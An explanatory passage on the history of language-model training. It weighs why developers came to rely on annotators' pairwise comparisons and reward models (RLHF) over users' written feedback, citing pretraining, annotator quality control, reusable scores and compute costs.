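Jin and colleagues in the FAIR group write that supervision from users "has historically been hard to extract", which led researchers to collect fixed sets of annotations instead. They think today's language models can extract it. Experiments by Scheurer and colleagues in 2022 support the claim that extraction was hard. When they asked GPT-3 models to act on written feedback, only the largest did so with much success. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't need to interpret written feedback, because each comparison records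 which response a person preferred.

RLHF needed generative pretrained models just as much, however. Labellers can compare answers usefully only if a model already writes some good ones, and the memory networks of 2016 could not write at all. The lack of generative pretrained models helps explain why neither method produced a general assistant in 2016. Pretraining then probably gave RLHF an advantage for a few years, because models learned to write acceptable answers before they could reliably interpret complaints about them.

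Quality control is the better documented explanation. OpenAI's summaries improved after the researchers began to train and supervise their labellers closely. Nie and colleagues similarly chose annotators' preferences as their main reward because they could control what went into that data, while data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Quality control explains why developers trusted paid annotators over users, but not why they asked the annotators for comparisons, since a company can also train and supervise people who write corrections.

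The reusable score is one possible reason for that choice. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 31,000 requests for which no person had judged the answers, and Ye and Benton's expert would have had to score about 100,000 answers without a stand-in. The saving in human judgments follows from these figures, but how much it influenced developers is an inference. DeepSeek's recent practice is consistent with this explanation, since the company still uses a model to judge the answers.

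Money and computing power determined the scale of the experiments. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling, and Han and colleagues used 256 Nvidia H100 processors for one to two days to train each version of their model. The 2016 experiment with human teachers used 10,000 short comments and a small network. But a lack of resources can't explain Meta's choice of method. The company built a 175-billion-parameter chatbot in 2022 and later trained Llama 3's main reward model on pairs of answers that annotators had compared.
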